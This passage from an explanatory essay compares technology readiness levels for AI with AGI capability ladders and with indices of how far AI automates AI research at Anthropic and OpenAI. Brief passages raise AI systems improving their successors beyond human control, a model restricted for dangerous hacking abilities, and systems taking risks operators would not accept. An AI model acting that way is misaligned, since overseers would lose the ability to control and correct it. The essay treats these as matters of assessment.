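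The nuclear rocket shows the limits of both methods. Reviewers in 1972 could have examined the whole design, found that NASA could fly it within a few years, and still been wrong about when it would fly, because the government ended the programme. A test that compared the engine's value with its cost, as DARPA's does for quantum computers, might have led reviewers to ask who would want it, but could not have guaranteed funding.

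Readiness levels and audits can also support each other. DARPA's reviewers need test results on individual parts to judge a whole design, and a manager with a list of low-rated parts needs a plan to know which of them matter. The audit's verdict can also be checked against a deadline. After 2033, anyone will be able to count how many of the companies that passed the final stage built a useful machine, which would give the reviewers the kind of track record that Mankins's and Bilbro's difficulty ratings never had.

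## Readiness levels written for AI technologies

Fusion and quantum researchers rewrote the nine levels because terms such as "relevant environment" had no clear meaning in their fields. AI researchers had the same problem, and others caused by how they build their systems. In *machine learning*, the approach behind most current AI, engineers write a procedure that adjusts a program, or *model*, until it performs well on a large set of examples, rather than writing the program's rules themselves.

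A model's behaviour therefore depends on data, and the data it receives in use can drift away from the data it was tested on. For face recognition this happened abruptly in March 2020, when people around the world began to wear masks. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, put the recognition of bare faces in crowded public places at TRL 5 to 9. They put software that also had to cope with masks and work equally well for all groups of people at only TRL 1 to 4. A model's readiness level can fall even when the model itself hasn't changed, as with the cryptographic function SHA-1.

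Many models also go on sale without the kind of mission that NASA's assessors start from. A *language model* learns from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. People use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about their symptoms, and its developer may learn of some uses only from customers.

Companies often release AI products such as chatbots before they have worked out how those products fail, because they can correct software after release far more cheaply than NASA can correct a spacecraft. A chatbot can look like a level 9 technology because it has millions of users, while its makers are still finding out what the level 8 qualification tests should have covered.

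### Ten levels for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) proposed a scale for machine learning that starts at 0. A larger group from universities, software companies and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expanded it in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021). They considered NASA's full procedure excessive for most software, but wanted to keep its review before each step.

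| Level | Stage | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Work out an idea and its mathematics |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Test the model on simulated or public data, and write down its requirements |
| 3 | System development | Rewrite the research code so that others can test and extend it |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Show that the model works on real data from a possible use |
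| 5 | Capability | Make the model part of a larger task and hand it to product developers |
| 6 | Application development | Write product-quality code for particular uses |
| 7 | Integration | Connect the model to existing systems and test critical cases |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Test the final product under expected conditions |
| 9 | Deployment | Monitor the product in use and prepare the next version |

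The reviewers change as the project advances. At level 0 the head of the research team decides alone, at level 4 product managers join, and at level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Before release, the team may run the model in *shadow mode*, where it receives live data but nobody acts on its output. Lavin and colleagues treat level 9 as a continuing duty to watch for drift rather than a one-time success.

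According to Lavin and colleagues, most companies skip levels 5 to 7 by taking a model someone else trained, adjusting it and releasing it. They also cite a review of more than 2,000 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19. The reviewers found that none of the models were fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

Each project keeps a *TRL card*, a short record of its level, data, assumptions and known weaknesses. A sample card for software that sorts images of brain tissue lists it at level 4, with accuracy above 97 per cent on the five main types of brain cancer. The card also records limits that the level and accuracy don't show. It assumes that all images come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, so a hospital with a different scanner would need a retrained model. A human expert must take part, and nobody has validated the software for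 other diseases.

The team also gives each requirement a risk score, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's value on a scale of 1 to 10. A requirement with a 30 per cent chance of failure in a component of value 10 scores 3. Like Mankins's difficulty grades, the score adds a forecast to the record of tests and depends on expert guesses.

Lavin and colleagues call a return to a lower level a *switchback*. A team that discovers a missing piece while joining parts may go from level 4 to level 2. Reviewers may send a project from level 6 or 7 back to level 4, often because budgets or priorities have changed. A return is compulsory when engineers change any part of a deployed product, as they routinely do with software but rarely with a spacecraft. The changed part goes back to level 7 or lower and has to pass the reviews again.

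### Meteor cameras from level 1 to level 9

One example is a NASA project that has watched the night sky for meteors since 2010 with hundreds of ordinary security cameras. Scientists used to collect the hard disks and decide by eye which streaks of light were meteors. In 2017, the Frontier Development Lab, a research programme that works with NASA, set out to automate this.

At level 1, the team studied what else the cameras recorded, including satellites, the tail lights of planes and the shining eyes of cats. At levels 2 and 3, it built a rough version of the whole process, from camera to result, and then improved the parts. At level 4, it trained models on real recordings, and a panel of scientists, engineers and product managers noticed that the classes in the data were badly unbalanced. At level 5, the team put the previous night's meteors on a public website, where users could check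 the model's decisions. Users' comments led to a better training method and new features at level 6.

Level 7 was difficult because the model had to work with equipment and software that other organisations had built years earlier. At level 8, the team tried a method for learning from a decade of unlabelled recordings. The method raised the scores slightly but wasn't ready, so the team sent it back to level 7 and released the rest. At level 9, cameras in Australia and New Zealand began to report fireflies and other insects as meteors. The team now monitors for such changes, and scientists can check the model's least confident detections.

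The fireflies show why level 9 needs monitoring, since no test on the earlier cameras' recordings would have revealed them. It is less clear how much the scale itself helped. Lavin and colleagues write that without the mixed panel, the team would probably have overlooked remedies for the unbalanced data. But they have no similar project without a panel to compare it with, and one of them belongs to the lab that ran the project. They also suggest recording how long projects spend at each level, which Peisen and colleagues had to reconstruct from engineers' memories, but Lavin and colleagues publish no such figures.

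### Readiness against generality

Lavin's levels suit a model with a particular use. In *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2021) consider technologies that people want to use more and more broadly. They introduced their method in *AI Watch* (2020), the first edition of the Commission's report. They draw a chart with generality on the horizontal axis and the ordinary nine TRLs on the vertical axis. A robot that vacuums floors is at level 9. One that also picks up objects, cleans walls and works around pets is much more general but at a much lower level.

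Each step is meant to include everything to its left. The researchers rate each step by the best system that any company or laboratory has, because others quickly copy AI techniques. They give a range where the evidence is unclear. The ratings below are for machine translation, come from the 2022 edition, and are now out of date. The last column is an informal update, not a readiness assessment.

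| Kind of translation | Rating published in 2022 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person translates with help from software | 9 | 9 |
| Software translates and a person corrects | 9 | 9 |
| Fully automatic, low quality | 9 | 9 |
| Fully automatic, high quality, restricted subjects | 1–3 | 9 for some subjects and languages |
| Fully automatic, high quality, any subject | 1 | In wide use, but not proven for all texts and languages |

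The rating for restricted subjects was probably too low even in 2022. Canada's weather service used a program called METEO to translate forecasts between English and French from 1981 to 2001, and translators had to correct only a small part of its output. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that experts still considered unrestricted translation a utopia in the short or medium term. Language models now translate almost any kind of text, and many people rely on them every day, so level 1 is no longer defensible. Level 9, however, would require good translations of poems, contracts and rarely written languages.

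Other ratings in the report are also out of date. The report rated language models that also handled images and sound at levels 3 to 5, and models with reasoning and common sense at 1 to 3. Companies now sell models that accept pictures and speech and solve difficult problems in mathematics and programming. Transcription of free speech with several speakers and background noise was rated 3 to 7, and is now an ordinary office product. The report put a program that could learn tasks in any domain from a few demonstrations at level 2, and predicted no breakthrough soon because people had already worked on the problem for decades. By 2026, companies were selling software agents that do many different computer tasks, though not always reliably.

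In these cases, technologies rated at a low level became commercial products only a few years later, whereas several fusion issues rated equally low in 2008 are still unsolved. The charts are not a random sample of AI technologies, so they cannot show how often AI technologies develop this fast.

The researchers hoped to use the shape of a chart for forecasting. They suggested that a steep fall, like the one in the translation chart, may mean that a field needs fundamental research and probably new technologies, while a flat line at medium levels may mean that the remaining obstacles are safety, ease of use or public acceptance. The steep fall in translation correctly showed what the products of the time couldn't do, but it didn't show what improving them would take. Much of the later progress came from larger and better-trained versions of a type of model that already existed in 2022.

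Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that the first three kinds of translation on the horizontal axis differ mainly in how much a person does, not in generality. Each technology has its own steps along that axis, so positions on different charts cannot be compared. However, an assessor using the charts must say which use a level refers to. The charts still record how thoroughly a technology has been proven, while the stages proposed for artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe what a system can do.

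### A merged scale and an automatic assessor

In *RAIL* (August 2026), Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez merged Lavin's levels and the Commission's with a 2019 scale by Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues that rates aspects such as the quality and legality of data. The merged scale runs from 1 to 9 and rates projects mainly by where their evidence comes from. Work at levels 1 to 4 has not gone beyond theory and controlled tests. Level 5 requires real data from the intended use, and level 7 requires a prototype in actual operation. Most of Lavin's levels move up by one, so a project at Lavin's level 4 is at level 5 on the merged scale.

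Several rules limit generous ratings. Plans don't count as evidence, and an assessor who hesitates between two levels chooses the lower. A project that includes a proven model doesn't inherit that model's level. If the makers claim a broad use but have tested only a narrow one, the assessor rates the evidence for the broad claim. A product in use without monitoring and a process for updating it stays at level 8.

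The assessor also looks for gaps in six areas: the definition of the task, access to data, the quality of the data, their legality, expert knowledge and the choice of algorithm. A serious gap limits the project to level 4 and a lesser one to level 6. The final level is the lowest of all these figures:

level = min(*E*, *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*₆, *r*)

Here *E* is the level the test evidence supports. Each *c* is 4, 6 or 9, where 9 means the assessor found no gap. *r* is 7 if a product in a regulated field has no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A medical program with evidence for level 8, a lesser gap in its data and no certification would be at level 6.

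RAIL is a program that applies these rules to a written description of a project. One copy of a language model rates the evidence, and six others each look for gaps in one area without seeing the others' answers. Ordinary code then takes the minimum. A final copy reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tested the program on ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution and compared it with a single language model that followed each of three scales.

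| Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRLs, single model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| The Commission's TRLs for AI, single model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Merged scale, single model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Merged scale, RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

They report no accuracy figure because no experts had rated the theses. They argue that 6.2 must be too high, since student projects seldom reach actual operation. This is plausible, given that one thesis received level 7 because its program had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. But a low average doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, since a program that gave every thesis level 4 would also produce one. On the merged scale, RAIL and the single model differed on only two theses, and RAIL took six times as long.

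Vasquez and colleagues report that an earlier assistant for ordinary TRLs matched the experts' rating exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more. This is encouraging, but eight prototypes are too few to establish how often the assistant errs.

One of the two disagreements exposes a weakness in RAIL's rules. A thesis on detecting tomatoes dropped from level 5 to level 4 because its author had written that the real test data were unbalanced. Under RAIL's rules, an area counts as having no gap if the description doesn't mention it, so a student who had never checked the balance would have kept level 5. Applicants for funding would soon learn to leave out gaps. NASA's assessors, by contrast, expect documents showing that a requirement has been met.

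### Trust as a separate rating

A high readiness level doesn't determine whether people should let a system act alone. Vasquez and colleagues describe a national security scale by Browne and colleagues that also requires minimum standards for governance, data, the people involved, and confidence in the system. In its case studies, commercial products at TRL 9 could fall to level 1 on the new scale.

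*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-dimensional scale that rates trust on a separate axis. Its authors developed the scale in a group from NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Ordinary TRLs assume human controllers, with their values and knowledge of the situation, but a spacecraft that decides its own manoeuvres takes over some of their authority. Engineers can easily measure its weight and power, but they must judge its decisions over a wide and poorly defined range of situations. Tests in orbit are expensive, and a wrong decision could cause a collision whose debris causes more collisions.

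Suppose a satellite's collision-avoidance software has passed every test, but its operators don't understand why it chooses a particular manoeuvre. They may switch it off after a few false alarms, as studies have found pilots sometimes do with warning systems. Too much trust is also dangerous, because people then rely on the software in situations it wasn't built for. A trust rating is therefore useful only if it reflects how much the system deserves to be trusted.

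### One language model, three uses

The levels below apply the merged scale's rules to a current general-purpose language model. They are illustrative, because a real assessment would need the test records of one particular model.

| Use | Evidence by October 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text for a person to edit | Years of use in ordinary offices, with monitoring and regular updates | 9 |
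| Software work without supervision | Agents write and test code in real companies, but people usually set the task and approve the result | 7 for narrow, repeated tasks; 5–6 for software work in general |
| Research without human direction | Agents can search the literature, run experiments and write up results, but people generally choose the questions and judge the answers | 4 |

For drafting, the editor is part of the system. The model's output is sometimes false, so the rating applies only if the editor checks it. If a company published the text automatically without an editor, that would be a different use with a lower readiness level.

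In software work, the amount of code that models write is weak evidence that they are ready for unsupervised use, because people supervise most of that work. An agent that updates old components every night and releases the changes by itself could be at level 7 if a company has tried exactly that. Its success would support only part of the broader claim that models are ready for unsupervised software work, which also covers unfamiliar programs, vague instructions and security.

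The research rating is the most open to dispute. An assessor could argue for level 5 or 6 by treating success on research questions set by people as a relevant test. But a system without human direction must also decide which questions are worth asking, and there is no agreed test for that. Under the merged scale, an undefined target counts as a gap and limits the level, however impressive individual results are.

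A strict assessor might rate all three uses at level 4 or below. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over copyrighted text in their training data, and the merged scale caps a technology at level 4 while the legality of its data is unresolved. Drafting text would then have the same level as undirected research, although millions of people already use models for drafting. The cap makes sense for an investor who fears a court order, but it hides what users have learned about whether the product works.

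These levels would not last long, because developers replace their models every few months, and under Lavin's rule each replacement sends the product back to level 7 or lower until it passes the reviews again. Drafting could regain its level quickly, because the team can repeat tests from earlier versions. In unsupervised work, a more capable model may attempt things its predecessor never tried, which the old tests won't cover.

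## Ladders proposed for AGI and what they measure

A TRL rates a language model for one use at a time. Many people also want to know how close AI systems have come to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. To answer this, researchers and companies have proposed *capability ladders*, whose ordered stages describe what a system can do rather than how thoroughly engineers have proven it for a stated use. Calculator software has been at TRL 9 for decades, but the best-known ladder puts it at level 0 because it isn't AI.

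### Performance and generality

The ladder in "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades systems on two dimensions. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of adults fluent in English. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which the system performs that well.

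| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None required | Calculator software | Online services that pay people to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
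| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system must reach the required performance on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple programs, but not at mathematics or getting facts right. They therefore put chatbots at level 1 overall, or "Emerging AGI". The September 2025 revision of their paper keeps this assessment, but the best systems of 2026 are far stronger in mathematics and would need to be assessed again.

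Nobody is responsible for awarding these levels, and Morris and colleagues set no pass mark. They expect that a system would have to succeed on a very high percentage of tasks, though probably not all, and leave the figure to future research. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 92 of 100 agreed tasks. It is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 90 per cent, but only an Emerging AGI if the mark is 95. If testers add twenty tasks and the system manages ten of them, its score falls to 85 per cent, although the system hasn't changed. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding tasks because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do.

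*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a ladder with fixed pass marks, running from AAI-0 (ordinary scripted automation) to AAI-4 (full AGI). To reach AAI-2, a system must, among other things, keep improving for at least seven days in a row in at least one field and leave a record of its changes that auditors can inspect. Fixed numbers make assessors more likely to agree on a rating, but the choice of seven days still needs a justification.

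Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat every system as either narrow or general. A program that only plays chess and one that handles all of a law firm's paperwork could then both count as narrow. The objection applies more to Morris and colleagues' table than to their definition, which describes generality as a range, though they don't specify where on that range a system becomes general.

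*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) rejects AGI as a goal and collects many competing definitions of it. If people disagree about what AGI is, a ladder can make the goal look more settled than it is. Morris and colleagues had already offered a reply, which is that a ladder lets several definitions coexist. People who said that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI meant something like level 1. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place nearer level 4. This reply is reasonable for comparing definitions, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a list of requirements to test against, as NASA's assessors do.

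### What a system can do and what engineers have proven

Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should concern potential, not deployment. A system qualifies once someone has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody ever deploys it. They argue that requiring deployment would add legal, social and safety obstacles unrelated to the system's abilities.

This is almost the reverse of how a TRL works. Suppose a new model prepares company accounts better than the median accountant in a laboratory test. It is immediately Competent at that task, but it might only be at TRL 4 for preparing an actual company's accounts. Its makers would still have to test it on that company's records, connect it to the existing software and find out whether staff notice its mistakes. Each of these steps could raise the TRL without making the model more capable. Replacing it with a stronger model would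 raise the capability but lower the TRL until the makers had repeated the tests.

The two kinds of rating overlap somewhat. Morris and colleagues want tests to resemble tasks that people value in real life, and they recognise that a system may perform worse in use than under ideal conditions. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but suggest it may have been only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write instructions that brought out its best work. A readiness assessor would treat the users' difficulty as a problem with the system and ask the makers to fix it before claiming a high level.

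Morris and colleagues rate *autonomy* separately, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4 AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work, and at level 5 it acts by itself. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose the level. For example, a teacher may want pupils to write without AI, however well it writes. Seeing an AI system work under close supervision therefore isn't enough to tell whether it can't work alone or people have decided not to let it.

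### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a ladder of five stages.

| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2: Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | Act for a user over several days |
| 4: Innovators | Come up with new inventions |
| 5: Organisations | Do the work of an entire organisation |

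OpenAI's executives drew up the stages and placed the company at stage 1, close to stage 2. The descriptions are easy to remember, but they include no test for whether a system has reached a stage. For example, an agent that works for three days and succeeds half the time might or might not count as stage 3.

AI systems also may not reach the stages in order. The tests for each TRL generally build on earlier ones, but an AI system doesn't have to act reliably for days before it can contribute to an invention. AlphaFold helped biologists with new research, although it couldn't hold a conversation or carry out everyday tasks. A system could reach part of stage 4 while failing stage 3, and the ladder has no rule for grading it.

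### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten domains using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on ability tests. Each domain contributes up to 10 per cent to an overall score, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

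Many of the tasks are adapted from tests for people. To test long-term memory, for example, an assessor might ask the system to recall an address from earlier in the day or the plot of a film it saw last weekend. Anyone can run such tests by hand and judge the answers, with no committee to award the score. Assessors may also use the best available benchmarks.

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The table shows each model's score in each domain as a share of the points available.

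| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Overall score** | **27%** | **57%** |

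Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Someone who cares mainly about office work might instead give knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20 per cent each and let the other seven domains share the remaining 40 per cent. GPT-5's score would then be

0.2 × (90 + 100 + 100) + (0.4 ÷ 7) × (70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) = 74

Someone who wants an assistant that learns on the job might give more weight to the three memory domains. A cautious assessor might apply NASA's weakest-link rule, so that the lowest-scoring domain sets the overall grade.

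| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| More weight on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 41% | 74% |
| More weight on the three memory domains | 24% | 44% |
| Lowest domain sets the grade | 0% | 0% |

The same test results could therefore put GPT-5 three-quarters of the way to AGI, less than half of the way, or nowhere. Its ranking against GPT-4 is more secure, because GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain and no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. If two models had different strengths, a change of weights could easily reverse their ranking.

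Averaging assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Sometimes it can, since a user can give a model with poor memory written notes from the day before. But in a job that depends on learning from months of experience, even perfect mathematical ability can't make up for poor memory. The lowest-domain rule exposes this weakness but leaves out everything else, including the large improvement between the two models. If GPT-5 gained perfect memory storage and nothing else changed, its average would rise from 57 to 67 per cent and its lowest-domain grade from 0 to 30 per cent.

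Both methods give 100 per cent only to a system with full marks in every domain, so they define AGI the same way but score partial progress towards it differently. Neither measures the remaining distance in time or cost. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose by 60 percentage points and the memory storage score didn't change, so the remaining 43 points of the overall score may include some that are much harder to gain than the first 57.

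Hendrycks and colleagues say the score covers abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not the combined skills of all experts, and leaves out physical skills. They also say it doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects, so a company would be misusing the score if it read GPT-5's 57 per cent as the share of its office work that the model could do.

### Profiles measured against people

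In March 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the measurements that its first ladder had left open, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The group, which includes Morris, objects that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people, and cites the work of Hendrycks and colleagues as one example. The criticism seems fair on the human comparison. The sample questions of Hendrycks and colleagues include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, so many well-educated adults would probably score below 100 per cent.

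Burnell and colleagues also use ten categories, which they call *faculties*, but choose different ones. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. *Metacognition* is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, which it needs to notice that it may be wrong. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

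The procedure has three steps. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty, and publish the ten percentages as a *cognitive profile*.

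A profile avoids the dispute over weights because it leaves the ten results separate. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median person in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. They would want to examine even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people covers the full range of human ability.

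A system's rating can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues use adults in general. Most adults cannot translate a Japanese contract into English, so a program that did it badly might still outperform 99 per cent of adults but fall well below the median professional translator. The program could therefore be rated Exceptional against adults in general and less than Competent against skilled adults.

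Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests in other areas were public, so models could have learned the answers. Google launched a public competition to create better tests, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

They also had to decide what counts as the system. Developers often give a model tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and better tools can raise the model's score. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. NASA's assessors similarly have to decide how much of a spacecraft a test must include.

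Burnell and colleagues say that even a good profile would not establish how mature a system is. They consider it critical to test the system on the actual work before it is deployed, whatever its cognitive scores. They would also measure its speed and its *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do. A system might score at the 99th percentile in planning and still take risks that no operator would accept.

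### Automation levels for AI research

Some ladders measure progress towards automating AI research. If AI systems could improve their successors without human help, progress might become much faster and harder to control. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) includes this idea in a three-level ladder inspired by Morris and colleagues. It puts the systems of the time at level 1. At level 2, AI could replace people in many tasks, but people would still have to help create it. The "ultimate" AGI of level 3 would not need that help.

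Epoch AI, a research organisation, has divided the work of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. It calls this a first attempt and asks for corrections. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this scale to measure its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale's main levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, test a solution and put it into use without human involvement.

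Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* also reports that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude therefore collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it. None of the work was at AL5.

Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories at several degrees of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

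Using Claude to grade Anthropic's own use of Claude is an obvious weakness. Both copies could make the same mistake about what leading a task involves, and a small change to the boundary between AL3 and AL4 could reclassify a large share of the work. The method could still reveal a real trend if it made similar errors in February and August. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of employees. They could regrade a sample of the tasks and publish how often they agreed with Claude.

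In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence, which relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about risk. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. The September index addresses some of these criticisms, since it draws on thousands of tasks and counts partial automation.

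Another critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, doubts that such figures show self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's new code. Marcus called the report a "bait and switch", according to Tom's Hardware. He argued that it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. Anthropic later found that no work had reached AL5, which is consistent with his description. But faster coding could speed up the development of the next model even if people make all the important decisions.

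The share of work that AI leads doesn't show how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent were a share of working hours, and Claude did that work instantly, the rest would still take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people have to check what it produces.

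In a newer study, between August and October 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data, unreleased test results and interviews to estimate how fast the company was making progress. According to the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers rather than working alone. This estimate is better evidence of AI's effect on progress than the automation index, but its range is wide and the 80 per cent figure is a judgement.

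### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has set two milestones instead of a scale. In autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by its own measurements, the company had reached the first milestone. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would work under human supervision, but Fortune (2026) describes it as able to set its own research questions.

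OpenAI reported that by mid-August its AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had worked less than the staff. OpenAI also reported that researchers wrote more code and ran more experiments, and that agents succeeded more often at tasks of several sizes. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

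eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the total. OpenAI itself warns that such measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that its computing power has also grown. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limit on progress.

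OpenAI hasn't published a success rate that a system must reach to meet the intern milestone, so OpenAI decides what counts as being able to do the work. A human intern who needed help with half of the longer assignments might still be useful, and so might an AI system. The milestone concerns research that people direct, so it is consistent with rating research without human direction at TRL 4.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's categories, but it used them to sort the text its agents produced rather than to rate how far the agents had automated each task, so its figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26 per cent. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases for this kind of evidence. OpenAI says governments should require companies, including OpenAI, to track their progress publicly.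 A law could also require companies to use the same definitions.

Automation levels come closer to readiness levels than the other ladders do, because they record real work in companies. But they measure how much of the work people hand over, which depends on trust and policy as well as ability. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI then used Astra less, although the model was as capable as before, and over the following week the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent.

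## Whether a readiness scale could grade progress toward AGI

Neither the capability ladders nor the automation levels show how thoroughly anyone has proven the parts of a general AI system, as TRLs do for a spacecraft. Anyone who thinks a readiness scale could do this has to defend six premises:

1. Assessors can specify the finished system.
2. They can list the parts that are still missing.
3. They can test systems in conditions that resemble actual use.
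4. Development passes through its stages in a fixed order.
5. The stage it has reached shows roughly how much time remains.
6. The assessors are independent of the developers.

NASA's scale doesn't need the premise about time, because it measures only a technology's maturity. But when people ask how close AGI is, they usually want to know the distance that remains.

### Choosing a target

Definitions of AGI differ in substance. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work. A system trained in advance on every existing job might meet OpenAI's definition but fail ARC Prize's, because it might need thousands of examples to learn a new job. An assessor rating the system's readiness for AGI would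 first need to choose a definition, just as a NASA assessor needs to know which mission a technology is for.

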